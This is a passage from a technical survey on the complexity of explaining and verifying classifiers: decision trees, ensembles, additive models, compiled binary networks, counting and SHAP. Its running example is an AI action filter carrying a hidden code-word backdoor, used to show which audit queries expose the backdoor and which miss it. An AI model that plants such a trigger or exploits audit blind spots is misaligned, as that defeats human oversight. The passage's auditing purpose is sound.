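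For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the minimum change query is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The query is therefore in W(Maj)[10] for 6 layers (t = 1) and hard for W(Maj)[11] for 36 layers (t = 11). So networks with 6 layers are strictly more c-interpretable than networks with 36, assuming that each class in the series is strictly larger than the one before, which nobody has proved, and that the number of digits in each weight is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons.

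This only weakly supports preferring shallow networks, because the theorem doesn't distinguish 6 layers from 12, and the query is already hard for W(Maj)[1] at 6 layers.

### Dropping features one at a time

Because smallest reasons are so hard to compute, researchers often settle for *subset-minimal* ones, which stop being sufficient if any single feature is removed. This is common in formal explainable AI, a research programme associated with the computer scientist João Marques-Silva. The usual algorithm starts with all n features and tries to drop each in turn, keeping it only if the remaining features would not be sufficient without it. Each of the n checks is fast for a decision tree. A ReLU network requires a call to a verifier for each check, which may be slow, but n calls are far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to check every set of features.

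The result depends on what the algorithm tries to drop first. Suppose an auditor wants to know why the filter allowed the action with the code word. If the algorithm tries a, b and c first, it drops all three and returns {d}. If it tries d first, it drops d, because {a, b, c} is also sufficient, and then cannot drop anything else. The auditor then gets the filter's public policy, which is a correct explanation but omits the backdoor.

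Listing all subset-minimal reasons would solve this problem, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that one decision can have about 2ⁿ/√n of them. For example, if a model accepts an input when at least 5 of 10 features are 1, the all-ones input has 252 minimal reasons, one for each choice of five features.

For a decision tree and a very small k, one can still find a smallest reason by trying every set of k features. With 350 features, there are about 7 million sets of three. Ordyniak and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, so the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with k.

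### Features that matter on some input

A *global* sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient on every input, so the features outside it never affect the output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that each model has exactly one subset-minimal global reason, which is the set of features that matter on at least one input. The order in which an algorithm drops features therefore doesn't affect the result. For the toy filter, this set contains all four features, so a global query always finds d.

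| Query | Scope | Decision trees | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check sufficient reason | One input | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | All inputs | P | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | One input | NP-complete | P | Σ2-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | All inputs | P | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

For trees and networks, the smallest global reason is easier to find than the smallest local one. In a tree, a feature matters if two leaves with different outputs have paths that conflict only on that feature. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about half a million pairs of leaves to compare. In a network, one verifier call per feature is enough, each a non-interference query with that feature as the secret.

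The reverse is true for perceptrons. Suppose a perceptron accepts an input if 4x + 6y + 10z + w ≥ 13. The feature w can only make a difference if the other terms add up to exactly 12, but their possible totals are 0, 4, 6, 10, 14, 16 and 20. So w never matters, although its weight is 1. With a threshold of 11 it would matter, because 4 + 6 = 10. Checking whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total, as we did here, is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers have many digits. So someone auditing a linear model for use of a protected feature can't always get the exact answer from the weights, even though the weights are the whole model. But if the weights are small whole numbers, standard methods solve subset-sum quickly.

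### Rule lists and ensembles

A *decision list* is a sequence of if-then rules where the first rule that applies determines the output. The toy filter can be written as "if d = 1, allow; if a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, allow; otherwise block", which is arguably the most readable form so far. A *decision set* has unordered rules that all give the same output, plus a default for inputs that no rule covers. Ordyniak and colleagues found that both are harder to explain than trees.

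| Query | One decision tree | One decision set or list |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient reason | P | co-NP-hard |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Find a smallest change | P | NP-hard |

Several rules can cover every input together even if no single rule does. The rules "if u and v, allow", "if u and not v, allow", "if not u and v, allow" and "if not u and not v, allow" never let an input reach a final "otherwise block". This is easy to see with four rules, but checking whether thousands of rules over hundreds of features cover every input is as hard as determining whether a formula is always true, even if each rule tests only a few features. The queries are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules, so a short list remains easy to explain however many features there are.

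An *ensemble* combines the votes of several models, often to improve accuracy. Random forests and boosted trees are ensembles of decision trees. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles with their members.

| Query | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Linear ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check sufficient reason | P | co-NP-complete | P | co-NP-complete |
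| Minimum change required | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ2-complete | P | Σ2-complete |

These queries are as hard to answer for both kinds of ensemble as for ReLU networks. Making the members smaller doesn't help. Suppose a formula is an OR of m ANDs, each tested by one tiny tree, and another m − 1 trees always vote "allow". The majority then votes "allow" exactly when at least one AND is true, so the ensemble computes the whole formula.

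Using fewer members helps for trees but not for linear models, because two linear models are enough to make the first two queries hard. If one accepts when a weighted sum is at least T and the other when it is at most T, both accept only when the sum is exactly T, so finding an input that both accept is the subset-sum problem again. The Σ2-completeness proof for smallest reasons needs five linear models.

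With k trees, an algorithm can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree. This makes the first two queries tractable for any fixed number of trees, but finding a smallest reason remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 75 trees with four leaves each have about 10⁴⁵, although both ensembles have 300 leaves. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter.

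### Additive models

A *generalised additive model* applies a separate function to each feature and adds the results. As a classifier, it accepts an input if β₀ + f₁(x₁) + ... + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ 0. A perceptron is the special case in which every function is a straight line. The functions can also be splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), small neural networks or boosted trees.

The perceptron algorithm also works for these models. For each feature, it computes how far the sum could fall if that feature took its worst value, then fixes the features with the largest possible falls. This requires finding the minimum of each function, and the difficulty depends on the function and its possible inputs. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) worked out how this affects the difficulty of explaining additive models.

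| Values of each feature | Functions | Smallest reason | Smallest change | Is a feature irrelevant on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short fixed list | Any | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| A large discrete range | Splines | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| A large discrete range | Networks or boosted trees | co-NP-hard | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Continuous | Splines | P | P | P |
| Continuous | Networks or boosted trees | co-NP-hard | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |

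If a feature has only a few possible values, an algorithm can find the minimum of any function of that feature by trying them all. For splines, calculus gives the minimum. For neural networks, finding the minimum is a verification problem, which can be hard even with one input. The last column differs because, with discrete features, the total of the other terms can skip over the narrow range in which a feature would make a difference, and checking whether it does is a subset-sum problem. With splines on continuous inputs, the total of the other terms takes every value between its lowest and highest, so there are no gaps to search for.

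Bassan and colleagues found no such dependence on the type of input for trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks. Because additive models do have this dependence, rounding their inputs may be a practical remedy. If a model receives age in whole years, an algorithm needs about a hundred evaluations to find the worst age. Rounding the model's coefficients can also make some counting queries tractable.

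Without rounding, smallest reasons for additive models made of neural networks can still be within reach of a verifier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, give an algorithm with two stages:

1. For each feature, use a verifier to narrow down the lowest value of its function, until it is clear how the features rank by the largest fall each could cause. These checks involve only one small network at a time and can run in parallel.
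2. Use binary search to find how many of the top features one must fix. With 30 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model.

The ranking guarantees a smallest reason. In the toy filter with the code word, the sum is 3 above the threshold, d can lower it by 3, and a, b and c can lower it by 1 each. Leaving d open uses up the whole margin, so a, b and c must all stay fixed. Fixing d alone also works, because a, b and c can together lower the sum by only 3.

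The experiments used one medical and two financial datasets and allowed only limited changes to each input. They compared the new algorithm with dropping features one at a time, either in a fixed order or in one based on how sensitive the output was to each feature. The table gives the average number of features in a reason and the average time.

| Method | Breast Cancer | Credit | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
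| Two-stage algorithm | 4.0 features, 36 s | 3.8 features, 133 s | 5.6 features, 318 s |
| Dropping, fixed order | 16.6 features, 635 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |
| Dropping, sensitivity order | 16.3 features, 637 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The two-stage algorithm gave much smaller reasons in most comparisons, although a good order did almost as well on the credit data. The two-stage algorithm was faster on two datasets and slower on the third.

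People usually interpret additive models by plotting each function at sample points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, each explanation took only 5 to 7 seconds on the two financial datasets. But a verifier could confirm only 31% of these explanations on one dataset and 25% on the other. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points that changes the decision.

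### Leaving out unrealistic inputs

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose sandboxed actions never need credentials, so b = 1 always comes with c = 0. Then {a, b} is enough to explain why the filter allowed an ordinary action. Adding c is necessary only to cover sandboxed actions that need credentials.

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied explanations that ignore such inputs. They add a second model π, which accepts realistic inputs and rejects the rest. A set S is then a sufficient reason if every z satisfies

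π(x_S ; z_S̄) = 1 → f(x_S ; z_S̄) = f(x).

In practice π is often a neural network, because recognising realistic inputs can be harder than the original task. Explaining a decision tree or a perceptron then becomes as hard as explaining a neural network. For both models, minimum change becomes NP-complete and minimum sufficient reason becomes Σ2-complete. To see why, take a simple model f that gives x one output and every other input the opposite output. Any change to x alters f's output, so finding the smallest realistic change that does so means finding the smallest change that π accepts, which depends only on π and x.

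A simple detector avoids this problem for decision trees. Attaching a copy of the detector's tree to every leaf of the original gives a single tree whose size is at most roughly the product of the two trees' sizes. Amir and colleagues extend this result to decision diagrams, but the extension seems to fail because deciding whether two diagrams ever accept the same input is NP-complete if they test the features in different orders. Linear models lose their advantage too, since minimum change is NP-complete for a perceptron with a perceptron as its detector. The two thresholds can force a weighted sum to lie between them, as in an ensemble of two linear models.

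### What a tractable class costs in accuracy

A developer who chooses a tractable model class may give up accuracy, and complexity results don't measure how much. Bassan and colleagues cite earlier work in which neural additive models achieved competitive accuracy on tabular data, where each feature is a column such as age or income. The loss in accuracy depends on the task, and some classes are provably inadequate for some tasks.

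Suppose a filter should allow an action exactly when the user owns the file, and that the user and the owner can each be Ann or Bob. An additive model gives each user a score and each owner a score, and allows the action if the two scores total at least zero. To implement the rule, the model would need totals of at least zero for the two matching pairs, Ann–Ann and Bob–Bob, and negative totals for the two mismatched pairs. No additive model can do this, because the matching pairs and the mismatched pairs contain the same four scores, so the two matching totals must add up to the same number as the two mismatched totals.

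A decision tree that reads identities as bits needs a separate "allow" leaf for each user, or 1,024 leaves for ten-bit identities. A decision diagram needs only about 30 tests, because its paths can merge after each pair of bits. Finding the smallest reason for a decision is still NP-hard for diagrams in general, but finding the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision remains easy.

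A designer could also add a feature for whether the user owns the file, and then even a perceptron would be enough. This works well when ordinary software can compute the feature reliably. But if a neural network has to infer from a conversation whether the user has confirmed an action, a sufficient reason that includes "the user has confirmed" explains only the last step of the decision. The network that produced the feature is still just as hard to explain.

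## Converting a network into a form that answers questions quickly

Developers who need a neural network may still be able to translate it into a more tractable form. *Knowledge compilation* means translating a logical description once, which may take a lot of computation, into a form on which later queries take polynomial time. This is worthwhile when people have many queries about the same description. *Knowledge compilation* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2024) gives the example of product configuration, where hundreds of thousands of constraints may determine which components work together, and engineers run many queries on them. A deployed filter is a similar case, because its weights stay fixed while it makes thousands of decisions that someone may want explained.

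### Two conditions that make queries easy

Compilation usually produces a circuit of AND and OR gates whose inputs are features or negated features. Such a circuit can represent any yes/no function, but without further conditions it is no easier to query than a logical formula.

A circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs to each AND gate have no features in common. An algorithm can then check whether the circuit can ever output 1 by working upwards gate by gate. An OR gate can output 1 if at least one of its inputs can be 1. An AND gate can output 1 if each of its inputs can be 1, because the inputs share no features, so the feature values that make one input 1 never conflict with those another input needs. This reasoning fails for u AND NOT u, because u and NOT u can each be 1 but not at the same time.

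A circuit is *deterministic* if no two inputs to the same OR gate can be true at once. Counting is easy when a circuit meets both conditions, because the share of the circuit's inputs that make an AND gate true is the product of the shares for the gate's parts, and the share for an OR gate is the sum of the shares for its parts.

The toy filter's rule, d OR (a AND b AND NOT c), is decomposable but not deterministic, since both sides of the OR are true when a = b = d = 1 and c = 0. Adding the shares would give 1/2 + 1/8 = 10/16, which counts this input twice. The equivalent rule

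d OR (NOT d AND a AND b AND NOT c)

is deterministic. Adding NOT d to the AND halves its share from 1/8 to 1/16, and the 1/2 for d brings the total to the correct 9/16. The algorithm visits each connection once, so the time it takes is proportional to the size of the circuit.

Counting under a condition starts with *conditioning*, which replaces the fixed features with constants. Setting a = 0 makes the long AND false and leaves only d, so the filter allows half of the unconfirmed inputs. Conditioning preserves decomposability and determinism.

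### A map of target forms

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen forms by how compact they are and which operations they support in polynomial time. The table lists the main ones, from most to least compact. DNNF stands for "decomposable negation normal form", and the first "d" in d-DNNF stands for "deterministic". "Hard" means no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

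| Form | Can the output be 1 with some features fixed? | Checking sufficient reasons, counting | Do two models agree on every input? | Does one model allow only what another allows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNNF: decomposable circuit | P | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| d-DNNF: also deterministic | P | P | Unknown | Hard |
| Free decision diagram: no repeated test on a path | P | P | Unknown | Hard |
| Ordered decision diagram: same test order on every path | P | P | P | Hard |
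| Ordered diagrams that share one order | P | P | P | P |
| List of all accepted inputs | P | P | P | P |

Each form can be at least about as compact as those below it, and much more compact for some functions. The gap between DNNF and d-DNNF depends on the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, but the other gaps hold without any unproven assumption.

The order of the tests alone can greatly change a diagram's size. For the previous section's rule that the user must own the file, with ten-bit identities, an ordered diagram that alternates between the user's bits and the owner's needs 30 tests. A diagram that tests all of the user's bits first needs more than 3,000, because it has to distinguish 1,024 possible users before testing any of the owner's bits.

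Darwiche and Marquis recommend listing the queries one needs and then choosing the most compact form that supports them. A DNNF is enough to check whether the filter obeys a written policy if the policy is a list of rules such as "never allow an unconfirmed action", because each rule becomes a query with some features fixed (can the output be 1 when a = 0?). If the policy is itself a complicated model, the last column of the table applies, and both models must be ordered diagrams that test features in the same order.

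These forms are for algorithms, and people may find them unreadable. Darwiche and Marquis say that a target form need not suit human readers and that the most powerful forms are unsuitable for them.

### What a compiled model can be used to find out

*On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) identifies which operations a form must support for various queries about a classifier. One such operation, *forgetting*, removes a variable from a description while keeping everything the description implies about the others. Another, *optimisation*, finds the accepted inputs that minimise a weighted sum.

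| Query | Operations that suffice | Result for the toy filter |
|---|---|---|
| How many inputs does the model allow? | Conditioning, counting | 9 of 16 |
| How often is a feature 1 among allowed inputs? | Conditioning, counting | d in 8 of 9, a and b in 5, c in 4 |
| Do all allowed inputs share a feature value? | Conditioning, consistency | No |
| Is a feature irrelevant? | Conditioning, forgetting, equivalence | No, all four matter |
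| Can raising a feature turn "allow" into "block"? | Conditioning, forgetting, entailment | Only raising c can |
| How far can an allowed input be from a typical one? | Conditioning, optimisation, enumeration | 4 features from a = b = 1, c = d = 0 |
| What is one subset-minimal sufficient reason? | Conditioning, forgetting, checking sufficient reasons | {d} or {a, b, c}, when all are available |

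The second row might lead an auditor to notice d even if no one had suspected it. However, if the backdoor required a 20-bit code, only about one input in a million would contain it, and the frequencies would hardly change. A query for any allowed input with a = 0 would still find the backdoor, because the query covers every input exactly.

Forgetting appears in the table because the paper's encoding of a classifier includes internal variables, such as the vote of each tree in a random forest. Neither DNNF nor d-DNNF supports both forgetting and the check for sufficient reasons, since DNNF lacks the check and d-DNNF lacks forgetting. *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) showed that forgetting is unnecessary if the compiled form mentions only the model's features. One can then drop features one at a time, as described in the previous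 section, and each check takes polynomial time on a d-DNNF.

Some queries remain hard after compilation. For example, finding a *smallest* sufficient reason is NP-complete for free decision diagrams, a special case of d-DNNF. Decision trees support all nine queries that Audemard and colleagues used in 2021 to measure computational intelligibility, while decision lists and random forests support none. But a tree is often much larger than a decision diagram for the same function.

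### Compiling a small network unit by unit

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, applied this approach to networks whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose units output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weights can be any real numbers, but every signal inside the network is a bit, so each unit computes a yes/no function of its inputs. In the paper's example, a unit outputs 1 if

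1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

If C = 0, either A or B is enough, and if C = 1, both are necessary. The unit therefore computes (NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B). Compiling a whole network takes three steps:

1. Turn each unit into an ordered decision diagram.
2. Connect the diagrams in the same way as the units. The result is a Boolean circuit for the whole network, but usually not a decomposable one, because different units may read the same features.
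3. Work through this circuit from the inputs to the output and replace each gate with a tractable circuit for everything up to that gate.

For the first step, an algorithm reads a unit's inputs one by one and tracks the running sum. Paths with the same sum can merge. In the perceptron version of the filter, a + b − c + 3d ≥ 2, the sum after reading a and b is 1 whether a = 1, b = 0 or a = 0, b = 1, so both paths continue from the same test. If all weights are integers, the diagram's size is at most proportional to nW, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For arbitrary weights, the bound is about 2^(n/2), and compiling even one unit is NP-hard.

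The third step uses *sentential decision diagrams* (SDDs), a special case of d-DNNF that generalises ordered decision diagrams by branching on conditions about several features at once. SDDs are useful here because their AND gates all split up the features according to one hierarchy, as *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) explains. Computing the AND or OR of two SDDs with matching hierarchies takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. But the result may be larger than either of them, and a long series of such steps can still take exponential time and space.

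### Questions about handwritten digits

Shi and colleagues tested the method on black-and-white, 16 × 16-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each network distinguished two digits. A 3 × 3 filter converted the image to a 7 × 7 grid of bits, a 2 × 2 filter reduced this to a 3 × 3 grid, and a final unit read those nine bits. With one filter per layer, such a network has only about 25 weights and thresholds. Shi and colleagues trained each network with smooth activation functions, then replaced them with thresholds.

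The network for 0 and 1 classified 98.74% of test images correctly, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. The SDD is far smaller than a table of all 2²⁵⁶ possible images. The shortest sufficient reason for one image of a 0 was three white pixels. The network classifies any image with those three pixels white as a 0, so it classifies at least an eighth of all possible images as 0. Shi and colleagues filled in the other 253 pixels to make an image that looks like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0.

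The compiled form also showed which pixels could influence the output. For most pixels, changing black to white could switch the decision in only one direction. Some pixels had no influence. Those on the right and bottom borders were outside the filters' reach. A block nearer the middle was within reach but affected only one second-layer unit, which never affected the final output. This proves non-interference, in the sense used earlier, for those pixels.

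Shi and colleagues then compared two networks with the same architecture that distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 2. The *robustness* of an image is the smallest number of pixels one has to flip to change its classification.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness, all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
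| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies are close, but the first network is much more robust. The figures for test images are probably more useful, because almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like noise.

To compute the average robustness over all possible images, the algorithm starts with the set of inputs that have a given output. It removes every input that a single flip would take out of the set, then repeats this with the remaining inputs until none are left. An input removed in round k has robustness k. The toy filter allows nine inputs. The first round removes eight of them and the second removes the last, a = b = d = 1 and c = 0, so the average is 10/9. Each round combines many SDDs, so the algorithm can take exponential time even after the network has been compiled.

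### Larger networks

No unit in these digit networks reads more than nine inputs. Shi and colleagues also compiled single units that read all 256 pixels, after rounding the weights. In distinguishing 0 from 1, one decimal digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy, and two gave 98.6%. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

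Rounding can leave only the weights 1 and −1, as in *binarised* neural networks. A unit's output then depends only on how many of its inputs have the favourable value, and a diagram that tracks this number needs at most about n² tests for n inputs. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used such counting conditions to translate blocks of binarised networks into decision diagrams and to measure robustness. Compiled networks can also speed up calculating SHAP scores, which measure each feature's contribution to an output, as in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023).

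But a network with simple units is not necessarily easy to compile. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, gave a polynomial-time translation from threshold networks with arbitrary rational weights to binarised networks. Because extra units can replace precise weights, binarised networks as a class are as hard to compile as those threshold networks, up to a polynomial factor.

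A more compact target form would help. Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* that tensor trains can be more compact than ordered decision diagrams and support the same polynomial-time operations. A tensor train computes a function by multiplying one matrix per feature, and the feature's value determines which matrix is used.

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) works in the opposite direction. It describes a method that learns a Boolean circuit from data and then converts it, gate by gate, into a ReLU network that computes exactly the same function, so the developer knows what each module does. However, knowing the circuit does not guarantee that queries are tractable, because the circuit may be neither decomposable nor deterministic. The clause-counting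 network used earlier to prove hardness also encodes a known formula.

Some queries may not require compilation. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that worst-case hardness rarely matters in practice, because SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. This argument is convincing when applied to random forests, where solvers have produced formal explanations faster than heuristic methods. It is less convincing for large neural networks, because the networks in the verification competition were so small. Shi and colleagues agree that solvers scale better for queries in NP, such as the robustness of one image. They see compilation as useful mainly for harder queries that involve counting.

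### Some networks have no small compiled form

In compilation, the time spent on the translation doesn't count against later queries. Even so, it is very probably impossible to compile every network into a small tractable form, no matter how long the translation takes or how clever the AI system doing it is. The argument comes from Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*. They stated it for logical theories, but it can be adapted to ReLU networks.

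The adapted argument uses a network that contains every formula of a certain kind at once. Take n yes/no variables and list all clauses with three literals over three different variables. There are 8 ways to choose which of the three variables to negate, so the list has 8·n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 clauses, or about 1.3 million for n = 100. The network has one input for each variable and one *selector* input s for each clause. For each clause with literals l₁, l₂ and l₃, it has the hidden unit

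max(0, s − l₁ − l₂ − l₃),

where a negated variable NOT x has the value 1 − x. With 0/1 inputs, this unit outputs 1 if someone has selected the clause and all three of its literals are false, and 0 otherwise. The output unit is

max(0, 1 − sum of all hidden units),

which is 1 exactly when the variables satisfy every selected clause. The network's size grows only as n³.

We can test whether a particular 3-CNF formula is satisfiable with a single query to the compiled form. We set the selectors of the formula's clauses to 1 and all other selectors to 0, then check whether the output can be 1 with these inputs fixed. It can exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

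A smaller version with two variables, u and v, and two literals per clause has four selectors, one for each clause in the earlier example. The output can be 1 when any three selectors are 1 and the other is 0, but not when all four are 1.

Suppose that every ReLU network had a compiled form of polynomial size on which this query took polynomial time. For each n, a single compiled network would then be enough to decide in polynomial time whether any given 3-CNF formula with n variables is satisfiable, even if that network had taken centuries to compile.

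Complexity theorists call such a reusable aid *advice*. The class *P/poly* contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with the help of a polynomial-length advice string, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. If such advice made the satisfiability of 3-CNF formulas solvable in polynomial time, all of NP would belong to P/poly, because that problem is NP-complete. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which few computer scientists expect.

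This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because NP could be contained in P/poly even if P ≠ NP. Kautz and Selman also proved a converse for their setting, that small tractable forms always exist if NP is contained in P/poly. So proving unconditionally that some theories have no such form would require solving a major open problem.

For some target forms, this limit holds regardless of how the open questions about P/poly are resolved. According to Darwiche and Marquis's comparison, there are formulas whose smallest free and ordered decision diagrams grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's size. A ReLU network can compute any formula with roughly one unit per gate, so some networks have no small decision diagram of either kind.

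### What this means for explanations

The compiled form could be a circuit, a computer program or a book in plain English. The argument requires only that a polynomial-time procedure can use it to answer the query. So unless NP is contained in P/poly, no language of explanations can give every ReLU network a short, exact explanation from which all queries of this kind can be answered quickly. Better tools for finding explanations would not help, because some networks would have no such explanation to find.

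An explanation that supports fewer queries could still be short. The argument uses an enormous number of queries, one for each setting of more than a million selectors when n = 100. If auditors only care about a fixed list of a thousand safety queries, someone can compute the answers once and store them. A table is also enough for "can the output be 1 with these inputs fixed?" if each query fixes at most k features, where k is a small constant. For example, "Does the filter ever allow an unconfirmed action?" fixes only one. With 1,000 features and k = 3, there are about 1.3 billion possible queries. Answering them all would be a lot of work for a verifier, but the number of queries grows only as the cube of the number of features.

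Another option, proposed by Kautz and Selman, is to give up exactness but not reliability by compiling a theory into two simple approximations, one stricter than the original and one more permissive. For the toy filter, the strict version could be "allow if d = 1" and the permissive one "allow if a = 1 or d = 1". The filter allows everything the strict version allows, so some unconfirmed actions get through. It also blocks everything the permissive version blocks, so no unconfirmed action gets through without the code word. The two versions disagree on confirmed actions outside the sandbox without the code word, so an auditor would have to check those against the filter itself.

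Kautz and Selman tested this on random formulas chosen to be hard, with up to 200 variables. For the largest formulas, very simple approximations settled 83% of random queries about two variables, and a solver handled the rest. A batch of 1,000 queries took 55 seconds, compared with 12,962 seconds for the solver alone. Computing the approximations took a little over an hour, so compilation saved time even for a single batch.

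For a neural network, someone would also have to prove that the permissive version covers everything the network allows. This verification problem may be hard, but it only has to be solved once. Size also limits how good the approximations can be. Kautz and Selman's original theorem shows that the best permissive approximation made of Horn clauses, a simple type of rule, can be too large to store in a tractable form. In such cases one has to accept a looser approximation, which leaves more queries unsettled.

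Finally, the argument concerns the worst case. The clause-selecting network has a separate switch for each possible clause, and there is no obvious reason why training on ordinary data would produce anything similar. The digit networks show that some trained networks have small compiled forms. Their units have few inputs, and neighbouring units take input from neighbouring pixels, which probably helped. No theorem guarantees that training will produce such structure in larger networks, and the attention layers in a typical language model let every position use information from all earlier ones.

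The practical way to test whether questions about a particular network can be answered efficiently is to try compiling it. If the result is small, every query that the form supports is tractable for that network, even if the same query is hard for its class in general. If the compiler runs out of memory, the cause may only be a poor order of features. In the file-ownership example, the order alone made a hundredfold difference.

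## Estimating how often a model misbehaves

A verifier can check whether a model ever produces a forbidden output, but the result is the same whether that happens on half of all inputs or on one in a billion. For a large model the answer is probably "yes" in most cases, so developers also need to know how often it happens.

Whether a model ever misbehaves depends only on which inputs are allowed, but how often it misbehaves also depends on how likely each input is. In the simplest case, all inputs are equally likely, so we can find the frequency by counting. The query that Barceló and colleagues call *counting completions* returns the number of ways to fill in a partial input so that the model accepts it. The toy filter accepts four of its eight unconfirmed inputs (a = 0).

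### Why counting is harder than deciding

For a perceptron, it is easy to check whether the given features guarantee "allow", because only the lowest possible weighted sum matters. Whether at least one completion results in "allow" depends only on the highest possible sum. The number of such completions depends on how all the possible sums are spread around the threshold.

The hardness proof uses the knapsack problem. Given a list of item sizes and a capacity, counting the sets of items that fit is #P-complete. The proof turns this into a question about a perceptron by giving each item a weight of minus its size and setting the threshold to minus the capacity. The perceptron then accepts exactly the sets that fit.

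The translation also works in the other direction. The filter's weighted sum a + b − c + 3d is highest at a = b = d = 1 and c = 0, where it is 3 above the threshold. Changing a, b or c from these values lowers the sum by 1, and changing d lowers it by 3. The filter therefore allows an input exactly when its changes, treated as items with these weights, fit into a knapsack of capacity 3. All eight subsets of the three small items fit, and the large item fits only by itself, so the filter allows nine inputs.

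Exact counting is hard only when the weights have many digits. If they are small whole numbers, an algorithm can track running totals, as in compiling a single unit, and record how many inputs lead to each. For 100 features with weights up to 1,000, it tracks at most about 100,000 totals. With 30-digit weights, there could be as many totals as inputs. For ReLU networks, however, counting remains #P-complete even with small whole-number weights.

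Perceptrons also allow fast approximation. An algorithm can estimate the count to within any relative error ε, such as 1%, in time polynomial in the size of the perceptron and 1/ε. One such algorithm, by Martin Dyer, rounds the item sizes so that only about n² totals are possible, then counts the sets that fit after rounding. It samples these sets at random and checks what fraction fit with their true sizes. A moderate sample is enough because at least one in n + 1 of the sets that fit after rounding also fits with its true sizes.

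Under standard assumptions, no fast method can estimate how many inputs make a ReLU network output 1 to within a limited relative error. Such an estimate would be zero exactly when the true count is zero, so it could be used to decide quickly whether the network ever outputs 1, which is an NP-complete problem.

| Query about a partial input | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
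| Does the model allow every completion? | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Does it allow any completion? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Exactly how many does it allow? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| How many, within a small relative error? | P | P | NP-hard |

Common failures are still easy to measure despite these results. Running any model on 10,000 random inputs lets us estimate the share of inputs it allows, with an error of at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence, however many features the model has. But if the true share is one in a billion, an estimate with that much error is useless.

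### SHAP scores

SHAP scores, a popular measure of how much each feature contributed to an output, depend on the same kind of count. For an input x and a set of features S, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others are random. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum is over all sets S that do not contain i. If someone reveals the features of x one by one in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in v when they reveal feature i.

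If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the filter's average output is 9/16 before any feature is revealed. For the input a = b = d = 1, c = 0, revealing d always brings the average to 1. The increase is 7/16, 3/8, 1/4 or 0 when d is revealed first, second, third or last, so d's SHAP score is the average of these, 17/64 or about 0.27. The scores of a, b and c are about 0.06 each. Dropping features one at a time, as described earlier, could return the public policy {a, b, c} and omit the backdoor, but SHAP gives d the highest score because it averages over all orders.

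The four scores add up to 7/16, which is the difference between the actual output and the average output. The scores add up to this difference for every model, so anyone who can compute all of them can also compute the average output, which amounts to counting. Computing SHAP scores is therefore at least as hard as counting.

Guy Van den Broeck and co-authors proved that computing φᵢ is no harder than computing the model's average output, as long as the features are independent. They keep each feature other than i at its value in x with probability t, and draw it at random otherwise. The average output is then a polynomial in t, and its values at n different t determine the total of v(S) over all sets S of each size. Doing this once with feature i kept at its value and once with it drawn at random gives φᵢ. If the features are not independent, the scores can be hard to compute even for trivial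 models.

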